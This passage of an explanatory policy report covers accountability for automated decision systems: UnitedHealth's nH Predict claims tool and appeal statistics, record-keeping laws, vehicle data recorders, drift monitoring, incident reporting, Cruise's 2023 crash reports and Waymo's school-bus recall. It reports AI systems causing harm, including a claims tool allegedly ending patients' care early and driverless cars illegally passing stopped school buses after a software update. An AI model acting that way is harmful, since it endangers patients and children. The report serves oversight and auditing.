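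UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The remaining claims rest partly on policy documents that said clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations are true.

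A 2024 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the allegations but doesn't show that nH Predict caused it or that the extra denials were wrong. Internal records of how often staff departed from the predicted date, and what happened when they did, would be much better evidence.

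### What appeal rates can and can't show

Only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint, and they are likely to have better cases than those who don't. The plaintiffs are therefore wrong to treat the 90% reversal rate as the tool's error rate, though the tool may still be inaccurate.

Official figures for Medicare Advantage show a higher appeal rate. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) counted 3.2 million requests that insurers fully or partly denied. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials, or about 306,000. More than 2.8 million denials were not appealed.

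To estimate the error rate among all denials, one has to know how much more likely people are to appeal a wrongful denial than a correct one. Call this ratio k. If every appeal reaches the right result, then:

odds that an appealed denial was wrong = k × odds that any denial was wrong

Reversals of 81.7% correspond to odds of about 4.5 to 1. The same figure then fits very different error rates:

| How many times as likely people are to appeal a wrongful denial (k) | Error rate among all denials |
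|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 82% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 40 | 10% |

On these assumptions, the rate can't be much below 10%, because successful appeals alone make up 9.6% of all denials. The inspector general's earlier figures of 75% for appealed denials and 13% for a random sample would roughly fit a ratio of 20.

Appeals probably do not always reach the right result either. If a doctor sends a missing test result with the appeal, the denial and its reversal can both be correct given what was in the file at the time. The patient still waited for care, and the insurer might have been able to get the result with a phone call. Insurers should therefore record why each appeal succeeded, separating new evidence from mistakes in applying the policy or reading the file.

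A successful appeal can also help people who never appealed. Suppose a rural patient wins because no home nurse was available for five days. The insurer can then reopen the cases of other patients in the same area whose payments stopped on a date that assumed a nurse would come the next day. It can find them only if it kept the recommended dates and the information they were based on.

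## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

The insurer can test its records by giving an auditor from another department 20 cases from a year ago and checking whether the auditor can establish, using only the records, what the system received, which version ran, what it output, what the human reviewer saw and did, and what followed. The auditor needs to be unfamiliar with the cases because the people who remember them may have left by the time a decision has to be reconstructed.

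### A record of one denial

This invented record covers a decision to stop paying for a rural patient's nursing-facility care.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 20718, 15 March 2027, 10:42 |
| Inputs, with source and date | Walks 50 metres with a frame (therapist's note, 13 March). Rural address (policy file, 2 January). Wait for a home nurse: blank |
| Versions | Stop-date tool 3.2.1, settings of 1 February; coverage criteria of 1 January |
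| Output | Last covered day 18 March; likely range 16 to 24 March |
| What the reviewer saw | The recommended date and the therapist's note. The screen didn't show the range, and she didn't open the discharge plan |
| What she did | Confirmed the date after four minutes |
| Her reason, in her own words | "Walks 50 m with frame, no longer needs daily therapy" |
| Notice | Sent 16 March |
| What followed | No appeal. Patient fell at home on 20 March and returned to hospital. Home nurse had been due on 23 March |

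An auditor who never met the patient or the reviewer can see from the record what probably went wrong. The tool had no figure for the wait for a home nurse, and the reviewer didn't open the document that might have contained it. The auditor can then search for other records with the same blank field. If the insurer had stored only the date, the decision and a code for "not medically necessary", the auditor couldn't have distinguished this denial from others with the same code.

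The last field is the easiest to neglect because the information arrives later, often in another department. The hospital bill for the fall may go to a team that has never heard of the stop-date tool. The insurer therefore needs to use the same case number in both departments.

### What each sector has to keep

No law in the four sectors requires a record quite like this one. The record-keeping duties differ in what triggers a record, what it contains, who may read it and how long it is kept.

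| Duty | What triggers a record | Contents | Who may read it, besides the keeper | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Events while the system runs | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Authorities, on request | At least six months |
| US Regulation B, for loans | Each application | The application, the information used and the notice | Regulators; the applicant in a lawsuit | 25 months for consumers |
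| Colorado SB 26-189, as introduced | Each covered decision | Whatever shows compliance | The attorney general, in an investigation | Three years |
| US mammography rules | Each examination | Images and reports | The patient and her later doctors | Five years, or ten if she has no more mammograms there |
| Medicare Advantage | The insurer's operations | Books, records and other documents | Federal auditors | Ten years |
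| Event data recorder in a car | A crash or something like one | Seconds of speed, braking and similar data | In the US, the owner and people with consent or a court order | Until a later event overwrites it, unless the recorder locks it |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It lists minimum fields for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, but not for scorecards or mammography tools. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a mammography tool, because a cancer that it missed may not be found for two years or more.

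Lenders have a similar problem. Regulation B requires them to keep records for 25 months after notifying an applicant of a decision, but a refused applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender with notice of an investigation or a lawsuit must keep the file until the matter ends. A lender that receives no such notice within 25 months can delete the file, and would then lack evidence for its defense if the applicant sued in the fourth year.

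The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B does help with reconstruction in one respect. If a computer makes the decision using only the items entered into it, the lender may keep those items instead of the whole written application. Those items are the inputs a later investigator needs to rerun the scorecard.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's text as introduced, retention periods start at different times for developers and deployers. A deployer keeps its records for three years after a decision, while a developer keeps version identifiers, changelogs and update notices for three years after creating them. If a developer releases a version in January 2027 and a lender uses it to refuse someone credit in February 2030, the developer could already have deleted that version's changelog. The wording is also weaker for deployers, whose records "may include" version identifiers. A lender should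 therefore save its own copy of each changelog.

Radiology's record-keeping rules are stronger for images than for AI results. The American mammography rules cover images and reports but don't explicitly cover AI scores. Device laws in the US and the EU require a unique identifier that can distinguish versions of medical software, which helps developers trace a faulty version to their customers. But these laws generally don't require hospitals to store the identifier with each result, so a hospital might know it received version 4 but not which women's images that version read.

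Patients insured through a private employer have an unusually useful right to records. If a claim is denied, the plan must give them the relevant documents free on request, including those generated while making the decision. That seems to include a tool's recommended stop date, if the insurer stored it.

An organisation subject to several of these laws can keep one set of records for all of them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) proposes a single evidence base for the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and works through credit scoring as an example. This avoids three versions of the same event, though each law still sets its own minimum.

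### What can be stored and rerun

A lender can store a full record of each loan decision because the records are small. If the inputs, score and scorecard version take up 10 kilobytes, 100,000 applications fit into one gigabyte. The lender can later run the old scorecard on the stored inputs and check that it produces the same score.

A language-model agent is harder to rerun because it may produce different text from the same input, and its supplier may have withdrawn the old model. The lender has to store the agent's instructions, the documents it read, every message, and every call it made to other software, so that an investigator who can't reproduce the decision can at least read how it was made.

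A hospital can store a mammogram and its score and rerun the tool as long as the old version still works, but it can't record what the radiologist paid attention to. A log may show that she had the image open for 40 seconds with a mark in the upper left, but not whether she looked at the lower right. Eye tracking, as in the reader study by Gommers and colleagues, would come closer, but it would be intrusive in daily work and still wouldn't show what she thought.

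Driverless cars produce more data than their operators can keep. If a car's sensors produce one gigabyte a second, that is about 58,000 gigabytes in a 16-hour day, or about 173 million for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The operator has to discard nearly all of it, so the rules for what to save also determine which incidents anyone can investigate.

### Recorders in vehicles

SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that without a human driver, the driving system may be the only source of information about a collision. The new UN regulations therefore provide for a data storage system for automated driving, which TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box. This system is separate from the event data recorder that many ordinary cars have.

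The data storage system keeps two kinds of record, according to a summary of its guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It logs time-stamped events, such as when someone switches the driving system on or off, when the car leaves the conditions it may drive in, and when it falls back to a safer state. When a trigger such as a collision occurs, it also saves a continuous stretch of data on the car's motion and sensors. An April 2026 amendment, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

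In Tempe, the Uber car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, so a recording of this length would have covered the whole sequence. It wouldn't have covered the events in Austin, where the car waited for an answer while other cars passed the bus. The first version of the UN regulations also leaves out remote assistance, according to a list of future work on GlobalAutoRegs, so investigators can't count on the regulations to preserve what a remote agent saw.

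In March 2026 the UN working group chose 10 readings a second over 2 for the next revision of the event data recorder rules. Carmakers objected to the burden, but regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing crashes. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres between readings at the lower rate and 2 metres at the higher one, so the lower rate might not show whether the car braked before a crosswalk or on it. In February, the group had still not decided whether the recorder's storage must survive a fire.

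Regulation No. 185 does not yet bind carmakers to any of this. The June vote was followed by a waiting period, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

### What a collision trigger misses

The following invented incidents show what data three possible triggers would save. The third trigger uses time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. If a car travelling at 12 metres a second is 18 metres from a child standing in the road, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds.

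| Incident | Collision | Hard braking | Time to collision below 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits a parked van | Saved | Perhaps | Saved |
| The car brakes hard and stops just short of a child | Lost | Saved | Saved |
| A cyclist swerves to avoid the car and falls | Lost | Lost | Perhaps |
| The car passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The car in the last row has an empty lane ahead and drives smoothly, so nothing in its motion suggests a problem. A trigger for passing school buses would help if the car classified the bus correctly and drove on anyway, but not if it misclassified the bus as a parked lorry, because the trigger would depend on the same classification.

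The working group knows about the gap in recording near misses. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a European Commission proposal of November 2025 for a time-to-collision trigger, along with the industry's position on it. In March 2026 the group still wanted to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording one would improve safety. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so recordings of them could reveal a fault before it injures someone. But even a trigger that caught every near miss would not record the school bus case.

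More sensitive triggers also fill the recorder's memory sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises an objection from OICA and CLEPA, which represent makers of vehicles and parts. They consider sudden deceleration an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for data that has to last several months. If a lorry's recorder has room for 50 recordings and the lorry brakes hard twice a day, the memory is full in 25 days, and new recordings then replace old ones. But investigators of near misses often want to see hard braking without a crash. A recorder could reserve separate memory for crashes, so that minor events can only overwrite one another.

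For violations such as the school bus, the best trigger is probably a report from someone outside the car. Austin's school buses have cameras, and the school district could send Waymo video of cars passing them illegally. The operator must still have its own data when the complaint arrives. It could keep a compact log of every trip for 30 days, with the objects the car identified, its decisions and any messages to remote agents. At 100 kilobytes a second, that comes to about 173 gigabytes per car. An investigator couldn't rerun the camera software from this log, but she could see whether the car had classified the bus correctly. Saving a few seconds at random each hour would take little extra storage and help find common faults, though it would probably miss a fault that occurs only 20 times.

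### Testing the records

Records usually fail in ordinary ways, and an organisation can test for most of these before it needs the records.

**The log may omit the model version or record the wrong one.** For example, a lender updates its scorecard on a Monday, but its log keeps showing the old version until someone corrects it on Friday. To find such errors, the lender can rerun a random sample of past decisions with the recorded versions and inputs. If 12 of 300 scores don't match, the estimated mismatch rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 6%. If all 12 come from one week, the version log is probably wrong, but if they are scattered, the inputs are a more likely cause. If all 300 match, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence only that the mismatch rate is below about 1%. The lender should compare scores rather than approvals, because many applicants would be refused under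 either version.

Many databases hold only the latest value, so the inputs to a past decision may have been overwritten. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant who is using 92% of her card limits. If she then pays down her cards, the database might show 10% a year later. Rerunning the scorecard would then produce an approval, and a correct refusal would look like a mistake. If someone corrects an error in her file, the evidence of the error can also disappear. The lender needs to save a dated copy of the values it used. It can test this by picking cases where a value has since changed and asking its staff to produce the old one.

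A nurse who reviews 35 files a day and picks each reason from a menu will quickly learn that "not medically necessary" is always accepted. The menu code is useful for counting cases but doesn't show which facts she relied on. An insurer can test its recorded reasons by giving a second nurse 50 of them, each with five patient files, and asking her to match the reason to the right file. She would get about 10 right by guessing, so a score of 12 would mean the reasons contain almost no information about the patients. The test also exposes free text that the first nurse copied from one file to the next.

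Sometimes only the supplier has the logs needed to reconstruct a decision. A deployer can check for this by picking 20 old decisions without warning and trying to assemble the full records within a week, using only its own systems. If it can't, it needs a contract that delivers a copy of the logs every day, since the supplier might go bankrupt, end the contract or be on the other side of a lawsuit.

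In 2019 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver assistance killed a woman in Florida. According to evidence at the trial in a lawsuit against Tesla, the car sent data about the crash to the company within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find the data, until an expert for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Most people in the victims' position couldn't find or afford such an expert. Tesla's lawyers denied that the company had hidden the data on purpose, and in August 2025 a jury held Tesla partly responsible for the crash.

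The draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make access easier by requiring that data from the storage system be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are in the car or elsewhere. People other than the manufacturer could then read the data, but national law would still determine who may ask for them. In the United States, a 2015 law gives the data in an event data recorder to the car's owner or lessee. This protects private drivers from their insurers, but it also means that when a company owns a robotaxi, the company keeps the data and an injured pedestrian has to go to court to get them.

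### Privacy and data minimisation

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a decision about a person contains a lot of personal data. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Checking a decision that someone can still challenge is a sufficient purpose, unlike keeping data in case it becomes useful one day.

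Privacy protections can make it harder to match a vehicle's crash recording to the crash it describes. The European rules for event data recorders in cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) would extend the exclusion to information about any user, as part of adapting the rules to driverless vehicles. These exclusions prevent a recording from revealing where someone was on a given evening, but an investigator who finds two recordings in one car can't tell from the recordings alone which crash each describes and has to match them to events in some other way.

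The data storage system can't leave out times so easily, because its purpose includes establishing when the driving system was in control. The draft guidance therefore restricts access to the timestamps instead of omitting them. This seems the better method for most AI decisions, because an organisation can decide later who may see a date but can't recover one that is missing.

An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by recording what the system used instead of everything available. For the rural patient, the insurer needs to record the therapist's finding and its date, not a second copy of her medical history. The insurer can store her name separately, so an analyst looking for blank fields sees only case numbers. It can also base the deletion date on the last day anyone could challenge the decision, and suspend deletion for cases in dispute. A hospital keeps the mammogram anyway,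 so adding the score and software version barely reduces the patient's privacy.

(Some organisations store a cryptographic fingerprint of the inputs, a short code calculated from the data. It can prove that nobody has altered a surviving copy. It can't bring back deleted data, so it doesn't pass the reconstruction test on its own.)

The conflict is harder to resolve for the compact log of driverless taxi trips. Over 30 days, it would show where thousands of passengers went, and its camera images would include pedestrians who never agreed to be recorded. The police might also ask for it. Leaving out faces and always deleting the log after 30 days would reduce the risk, but a log detailed enough to investigate a school bus complaint will still contain some information about people who did nothing wrong.

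### The incentive not to record

A company's own records can be the best evidence against it. The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim came from Cigna's internal documents, so an insurer that read about it might stop measuring review times. American courts can punish a company for destroying electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but they are much less able to punish it for never creating that evidence.

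Europe's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar limit. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence it has and, if the developer refuses, presume that its product was defective. Because the order covers only evidence the developer has, a developer that kept no records does not face this presumption for failing to disclose them. UN negotiators have agreed that determining liability is not the main purpose of the data storage system, though others may use its data to do so, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

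Good records also protect a company that has acted well. A hospital that can show which score its radiologist saw, and that she recalled the woman anyway, has a defence it would lack without the log. But this mainly encourages record-keeping by companies that expect their records to look good. For the others, the law has to specify in advance which fields to record, as the UN regulations do for vehicles, and treat a missing field as evidence against the company. If an insurer can't show that a nurse opened the file, a court or an appeal body could presume that she didn't.

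Airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, but US law restricts the release of the recordings and their use in lawsuits, partly so that pilots accept being recorded. Similar limits might be fair for records of near misses, where nobody has been hurt and the aim is to find faults early. They would be a bad idea for records of denied claims, because the patient who lost her care most needs to use the record.

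## Monitoring, reporting incidents and updating the system

Records can protect future patients and passengers only if someone reads them while the system is still in use. A model that passed every test may become inaccurate within months because of changes in the people it serves, the equipment around it or its own software. The organisation has to notice these changes, report serious failures, repair the system and switch it off if the repair doesn't work.

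### Signals in the order they arrive

Signs of trouble arrive at very different speeds. The times below are rough and describe the example cases.

| Signal | Loan scorecard | Health claims tool | Mammography tool | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as more blank fields | Same day | Same day | Same day | Seconds |
| Outputs, such as the share refused or flagged | Days | Days | Days to weeks | Seconds |
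| Overrides | Days | Days | Minutes to days | Seconds, if the car asks for help |
| Complaints | Weeks | Days for a fast appeal, otherwise weeks | Years, if ever | Hours to weeks |
| Outcomes | A year or more, and only for accepted applicants | About a month for a return to hospital; a wrongful denial may never come to light | Weeks after a recall; two years or more for a missed cancer | At once for a crash; a traffic violation only if someone records it |

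The early signs of a failing system are also the hardest to interpret. If a lender's refusal rate jumps from 30% to 40%, the scorecard may be failing, or it may be correctly refusing riskier applicants who were attracted by an advertisement. Defaults would show which explanation is right, but by then the lender has made another year of loans. The lender can find out sooner by counting borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months.

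Early signals can still be enough to act on. At the London screening sites, the share of women flagged showed within about two weeks that the threshold was wrong, long before anyone could have counted missed cancers. The health insurer could have found its rural problem even sooner by counting the files that didn't record the wait for a home nurse.

### The population stability index

Lenders often summarise changes in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores from the development period into bands, then compare the share of people in each band with the share now:

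PSI = sum over all bands of (observed share − expected share) × ln(observed share / expected share)

Here is an invented example with four bands of predicted default risk.

| Band | Expected | Observed | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest risk | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |

The total is about 0.085. Lenders customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change, so this result would not raise an alarm. Yet the lowest-risk band has shrunk by two-fifths. If borrowers in the four bands default at rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 9%, the new mix raises the overall rate from 4% to 4.8%, or 80 more defaults per 10,000 loans.

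The usual limits also don't depend on the number of cases. With 10,000 applicants, a shift of this size can't be due to chance. With 60 patients, the same percentages would mean 9, 15, 15 and 21 people instead of 15 in each band, which could easily be due to chance. A validator should therefore look at the bands themselves and work out the consequences of the shift.

A low PSI can't rule out the other kind of drift, in which the inputs stay the same but their relation to outcomes changes. If a recession doubles the default rate in every band before it changes anyone's score, the PSI remains zero.

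### Monitoring in one hospital

The hypothetical hospital that reads 4,000 mammograms a year reads about 333 a month. If its tool normally flags 5.5% of them, the hospital should expect about 18 flags a month, with a standard error of about 4. If a shift in scores doubled the number of flags, staff would notice in the first month.

A loss of sensitivity is much harder to detect. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about five of the hospital's 24 cancers a year instead of two or three, which the hospital could easily mistake for bad luck. After every software update, the hospital can rerun the tool on a fixed set of old images with known diagnoses. This would reveal a change in the software but not the effect of a new X-ray machine.

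Pooling helps here, as it does in the first review. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs the Assess-AI registry, which lets hospitals compare an AI tool's results with radiologists' reports and with results from other hospitals. The comparison is quick because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. But a radiologist who saw the AI's marks before writing her report may have repeated its mistake, and the registry would then count the mistake as agreement. Hospitals therefore still need to add biopsy results and later cancers when they become known.

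### Which failures companies have to report

An organisation that finds a fault may be the only one that knows about it. Reporting rules are meant to make organisations tell regulators, and sometimes the public, in time to prevent a repeat.

Driverless cars have the fastest public reporting in the United States. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. They must report less serious crashes monthly, mostly those with more than $1,000 of damage. The deadline runs from when the company hears an allegation, even an unverified one. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

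NHTSA's crash-reporting order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it does not require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone. The agency opened its school-bus investigation after a media report.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to widen the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency kept it unchanged and objected that reports of near misses would add to the burden on industry. It estimates the present burden at 19,208 hours a year across all companies, about the work of 11 full-time employees. A duty to report every near miss might multiply that, because the term has no agreed definition. NHTSA could avoid the problem by listing a few violations that are easy to define, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed construction zone. The agency plans to turn the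 order into a permanent rule, which would be a good opportunity to add such a list.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) objects that companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. The version matters most after a repair, because outsiders can't check whether the repair worked if they can't tell old software from new.

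Under the UN regulations, the duty to report problems in service could cover a school-bus violation that didn't involve a crash, but the duty won't apply until the regulations are in force.

Developers of medical devices in the United States usually have 30 days to report to the FDA a death or serious injury that their product may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the developer, and serious injuries to the developer, within 10 working days. The FDA publishes many of these reports. The system works well for a pump that delivers the wrong dose. But a mammography tool with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works normally, so a single missed cancer doesn't look like a malfunction and may go unreported.

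Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if it may have caused a death. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a credit scorecard that illegally discriminates might qualify, but a merely inaccurate one would not. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of these rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries.

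| Event | Report in the United States | Report in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi hits a pedestrian | To NHTSA within five days, mostly public | To the vehicle authority |
| A driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus without a crash | No crash report | Depends on the in-service rules |
| A mammography tool misses a cancer | To the FDA, if someone suspects the tool | Under device law, if someone suspects the tool |
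| A faulty scorecard refuses 10,000 good applicants | No comparable public report | Under the AI Act, if the fault breaches a law on fundamental rights |
| A private insurer's tool ends care too early | No comparable public report | Apparently none under the AI Act |

The CFPB publishes consumers' complaints about lenders, and since 2026 many American health insurers have had to publish each year how many requests for advance approval of care they refused and how many appeals succeeded. But neither source shows which decisions were wrong or which involved AI. A company that finds its software has wrongly refused thousands of people can correct the decisions without announcing it, and its competitors may keep using the same supplier's software without knowing about the fault.

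A regulator could require an insurer or lender to file a report whenever it finds that a single error in its data, software or settings changed at least 100 decisions. The report would state the software version, the number of people affected and how the company is putting things right. Reporting each fault in this way would be practical, but reporting every wrongful refusal would not, because most wrongful refusals go undetected.

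### Cruise in October 2023

An incident report can be filed on time and still omit the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff met officials the day after the crash and played a video, but they didn't mention the dragging, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had not seen that part. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that the staff had meant to show the dragging on video without describing it, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings.

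On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports and to pay a $500,000 criminal fine over a false one. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise is the only company to have lost both permits.

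The first impact was largely the human driver's fault, and Cruise might have survived it. Regulators most needed to know about the pullover, because it was a fault in Cruise's own system that could have injured someone else the next day. A report with boxes for "pedestrian hit" and "injury" but no narrative would not have shown the pullover, which is a reason not to let companies keep the narrative confidential by default.

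### Changing a system that is already in use

Most faults in software call for an update, but an update can also cause a fault. The sectors control updates at different points.

A US bank does not need a regulator's approval to change a scorecard, and it decides how much to revalidate based on how material the model is. A useful check is to run the old and new versions on the same applicants and look at everyone whose decision changes, a group lenders call the swap set. Suppose the new version approves 500 people whom the old one refuses, and refuses 500 whom the old one approves. The approval rate stays the same and the AUC may barely change, but 1,000 people get a different decision. The validator should find out who they are before the new version takes effect.

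Medical devices in the US traditionally needed a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the developer get some changes approved in advance. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan consists of a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the protocol.

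For a mammography tool, the plan might allow the developer to retrain the model for one new make of X-ray machine. The protocol could require a test on that machine's scans of 500 women with cancer and 10,000 healthy women, and forbid release if sensitivity fell below 88% or specificity below 95%. The plan wouldn't allow the developer to extend the tool to women with symptoms, because that would be a new use. Similarly, the EU AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the developer planned and documented at the first one.

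The plan controls only what the developer does, so each hospital still has to recheck its own threshold after an authorised update. The hospital can do this in time only if the developer announces the update before installing it.

In the United States, a company can change the software in its driverless cars whenever it likes. The regulator's formal tool is the recall, which traditionally meant writing to owners and bringing cars into a garage. A company that owns all its cars and updates them over the air may finish the repair before it files the recall.

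A change control plan would suit driverless cars and claims tools better than recalls do, because the developer must set the test for an update before knowing the result. Such a plan is less necessary for loan scorecards, though a lender could adopt its three parts internally.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one cause of its school-bus violations to a software update. The update, which Waymo released on 20 August 2025 and most of the fleet had by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

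Nobody had changed the rule about school buses. A test of the new prediction software on ordinary traffic might have shown an improvement without showing how the software handled school buses. A better check would have been to use the lenders' swap set method. Waymo could have run the old and new versions on recorded encounters with stopped buses and looked at every case where the old version waited and the new one moved.

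Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that violations had become more frequent and identified the cause. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation into a case in Atlanta, where a Waymo car had come out of a side street and driven around the front of a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

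Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a repair without waiting for its next regular release. It installed the repair in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it wrote to the school district in Austin that updates were in place.

Fifteen days later Austin ISD replied angrily in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district's lawyer counted 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. Five had happened since Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The earlier rate would have produced about three violations in 15 days, so the five showed no sign of improvement, although some of the cars may not yet have had the repair.

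The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment". CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district had counted a 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the repair was complete. Atlanta's schools knew of six cases.

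On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least eight of the district's 20 citations must have had another cause or one that Waymo hadn't established. The recall concerned cars that stopped or were stopping and then drove on, but School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a district official's complaint that some cars didn't stop at all before passing a bus.

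The violations continued into 2026. In January a remote agent wrongly told a waiting car that it was not facing an active school bus. The November repair couldn't have prevented this mistake. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March, which happened while children were boarding.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the repair.

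Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is consistent with the later incidents, which may all have happened between November and March. Schools were open for perhaps 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at 1.5 violations a week Austin alone would have had about 30. Having none would be strong evidence of improvement if the bus cameras were working and the district was still issuing citations as before. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it, so the absence of citations is little evidence about cities whose buses have no cameras. It also doesn't explain why the first repair wasn't enough.

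### What a test of the repair should have contained

Waymo reports that it validated the repair before installing it but doesn't describe how. A good test would have begun by replaying each known violation with both the old software and the new. If the new software still drove past the bus in some replays, Waymo would have known before installing it that those violations had a different cause and the repair was incomplete.

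The next step is to vary the test conditions. The Atlanta car came from a side street, so the test needed to include approaches to the bus from every direction. It also needed buses with half-extended arms, buses with different lights and buses partly hidden by other vehicles. According to The Independent, Waymo and the Austin district collected data together on light patterns. That work was useful, but it should have come before the assurance that the problem was solved. The test also had to include the remote agents, since they can give a wrong answer even when the car correctly requests help.

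By the same formula as for crashes, at 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would have needed two school weeks on the road in Austin without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. It would have needed 20 such weeks, more than half a school year, to show that the rate had fallen by nine-tenths. So a promise made on the day the installation began couldn't have been based on road evidence. Waymo could have gathered evidence faster by testing its cars around borrowed school buses parked on a test track.

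Waymo also needed to know how many stopped buses its cars met. Five violations would be a terrible record over 50 encounters but might compare well with human drivers over 50,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle, along with the software version in each incident, the role of remote assistance, and the measures used to assess the cars. Waymo could have answered these questions itself before declaring the repair complete. Because it installed the software over 12 days, it could also have compared cars that had the update with those still waiting for it on the same streets.

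Waymo should have decided in advance what result would count as failure. For example, it could have committed to keeping its cars away from school routes at school times if an updated car illegally passed even one stopped bus. Under that rule, the district's 20th citation would have led to a restriction instead of an argument about risk.

### Closed lanes and the California ban

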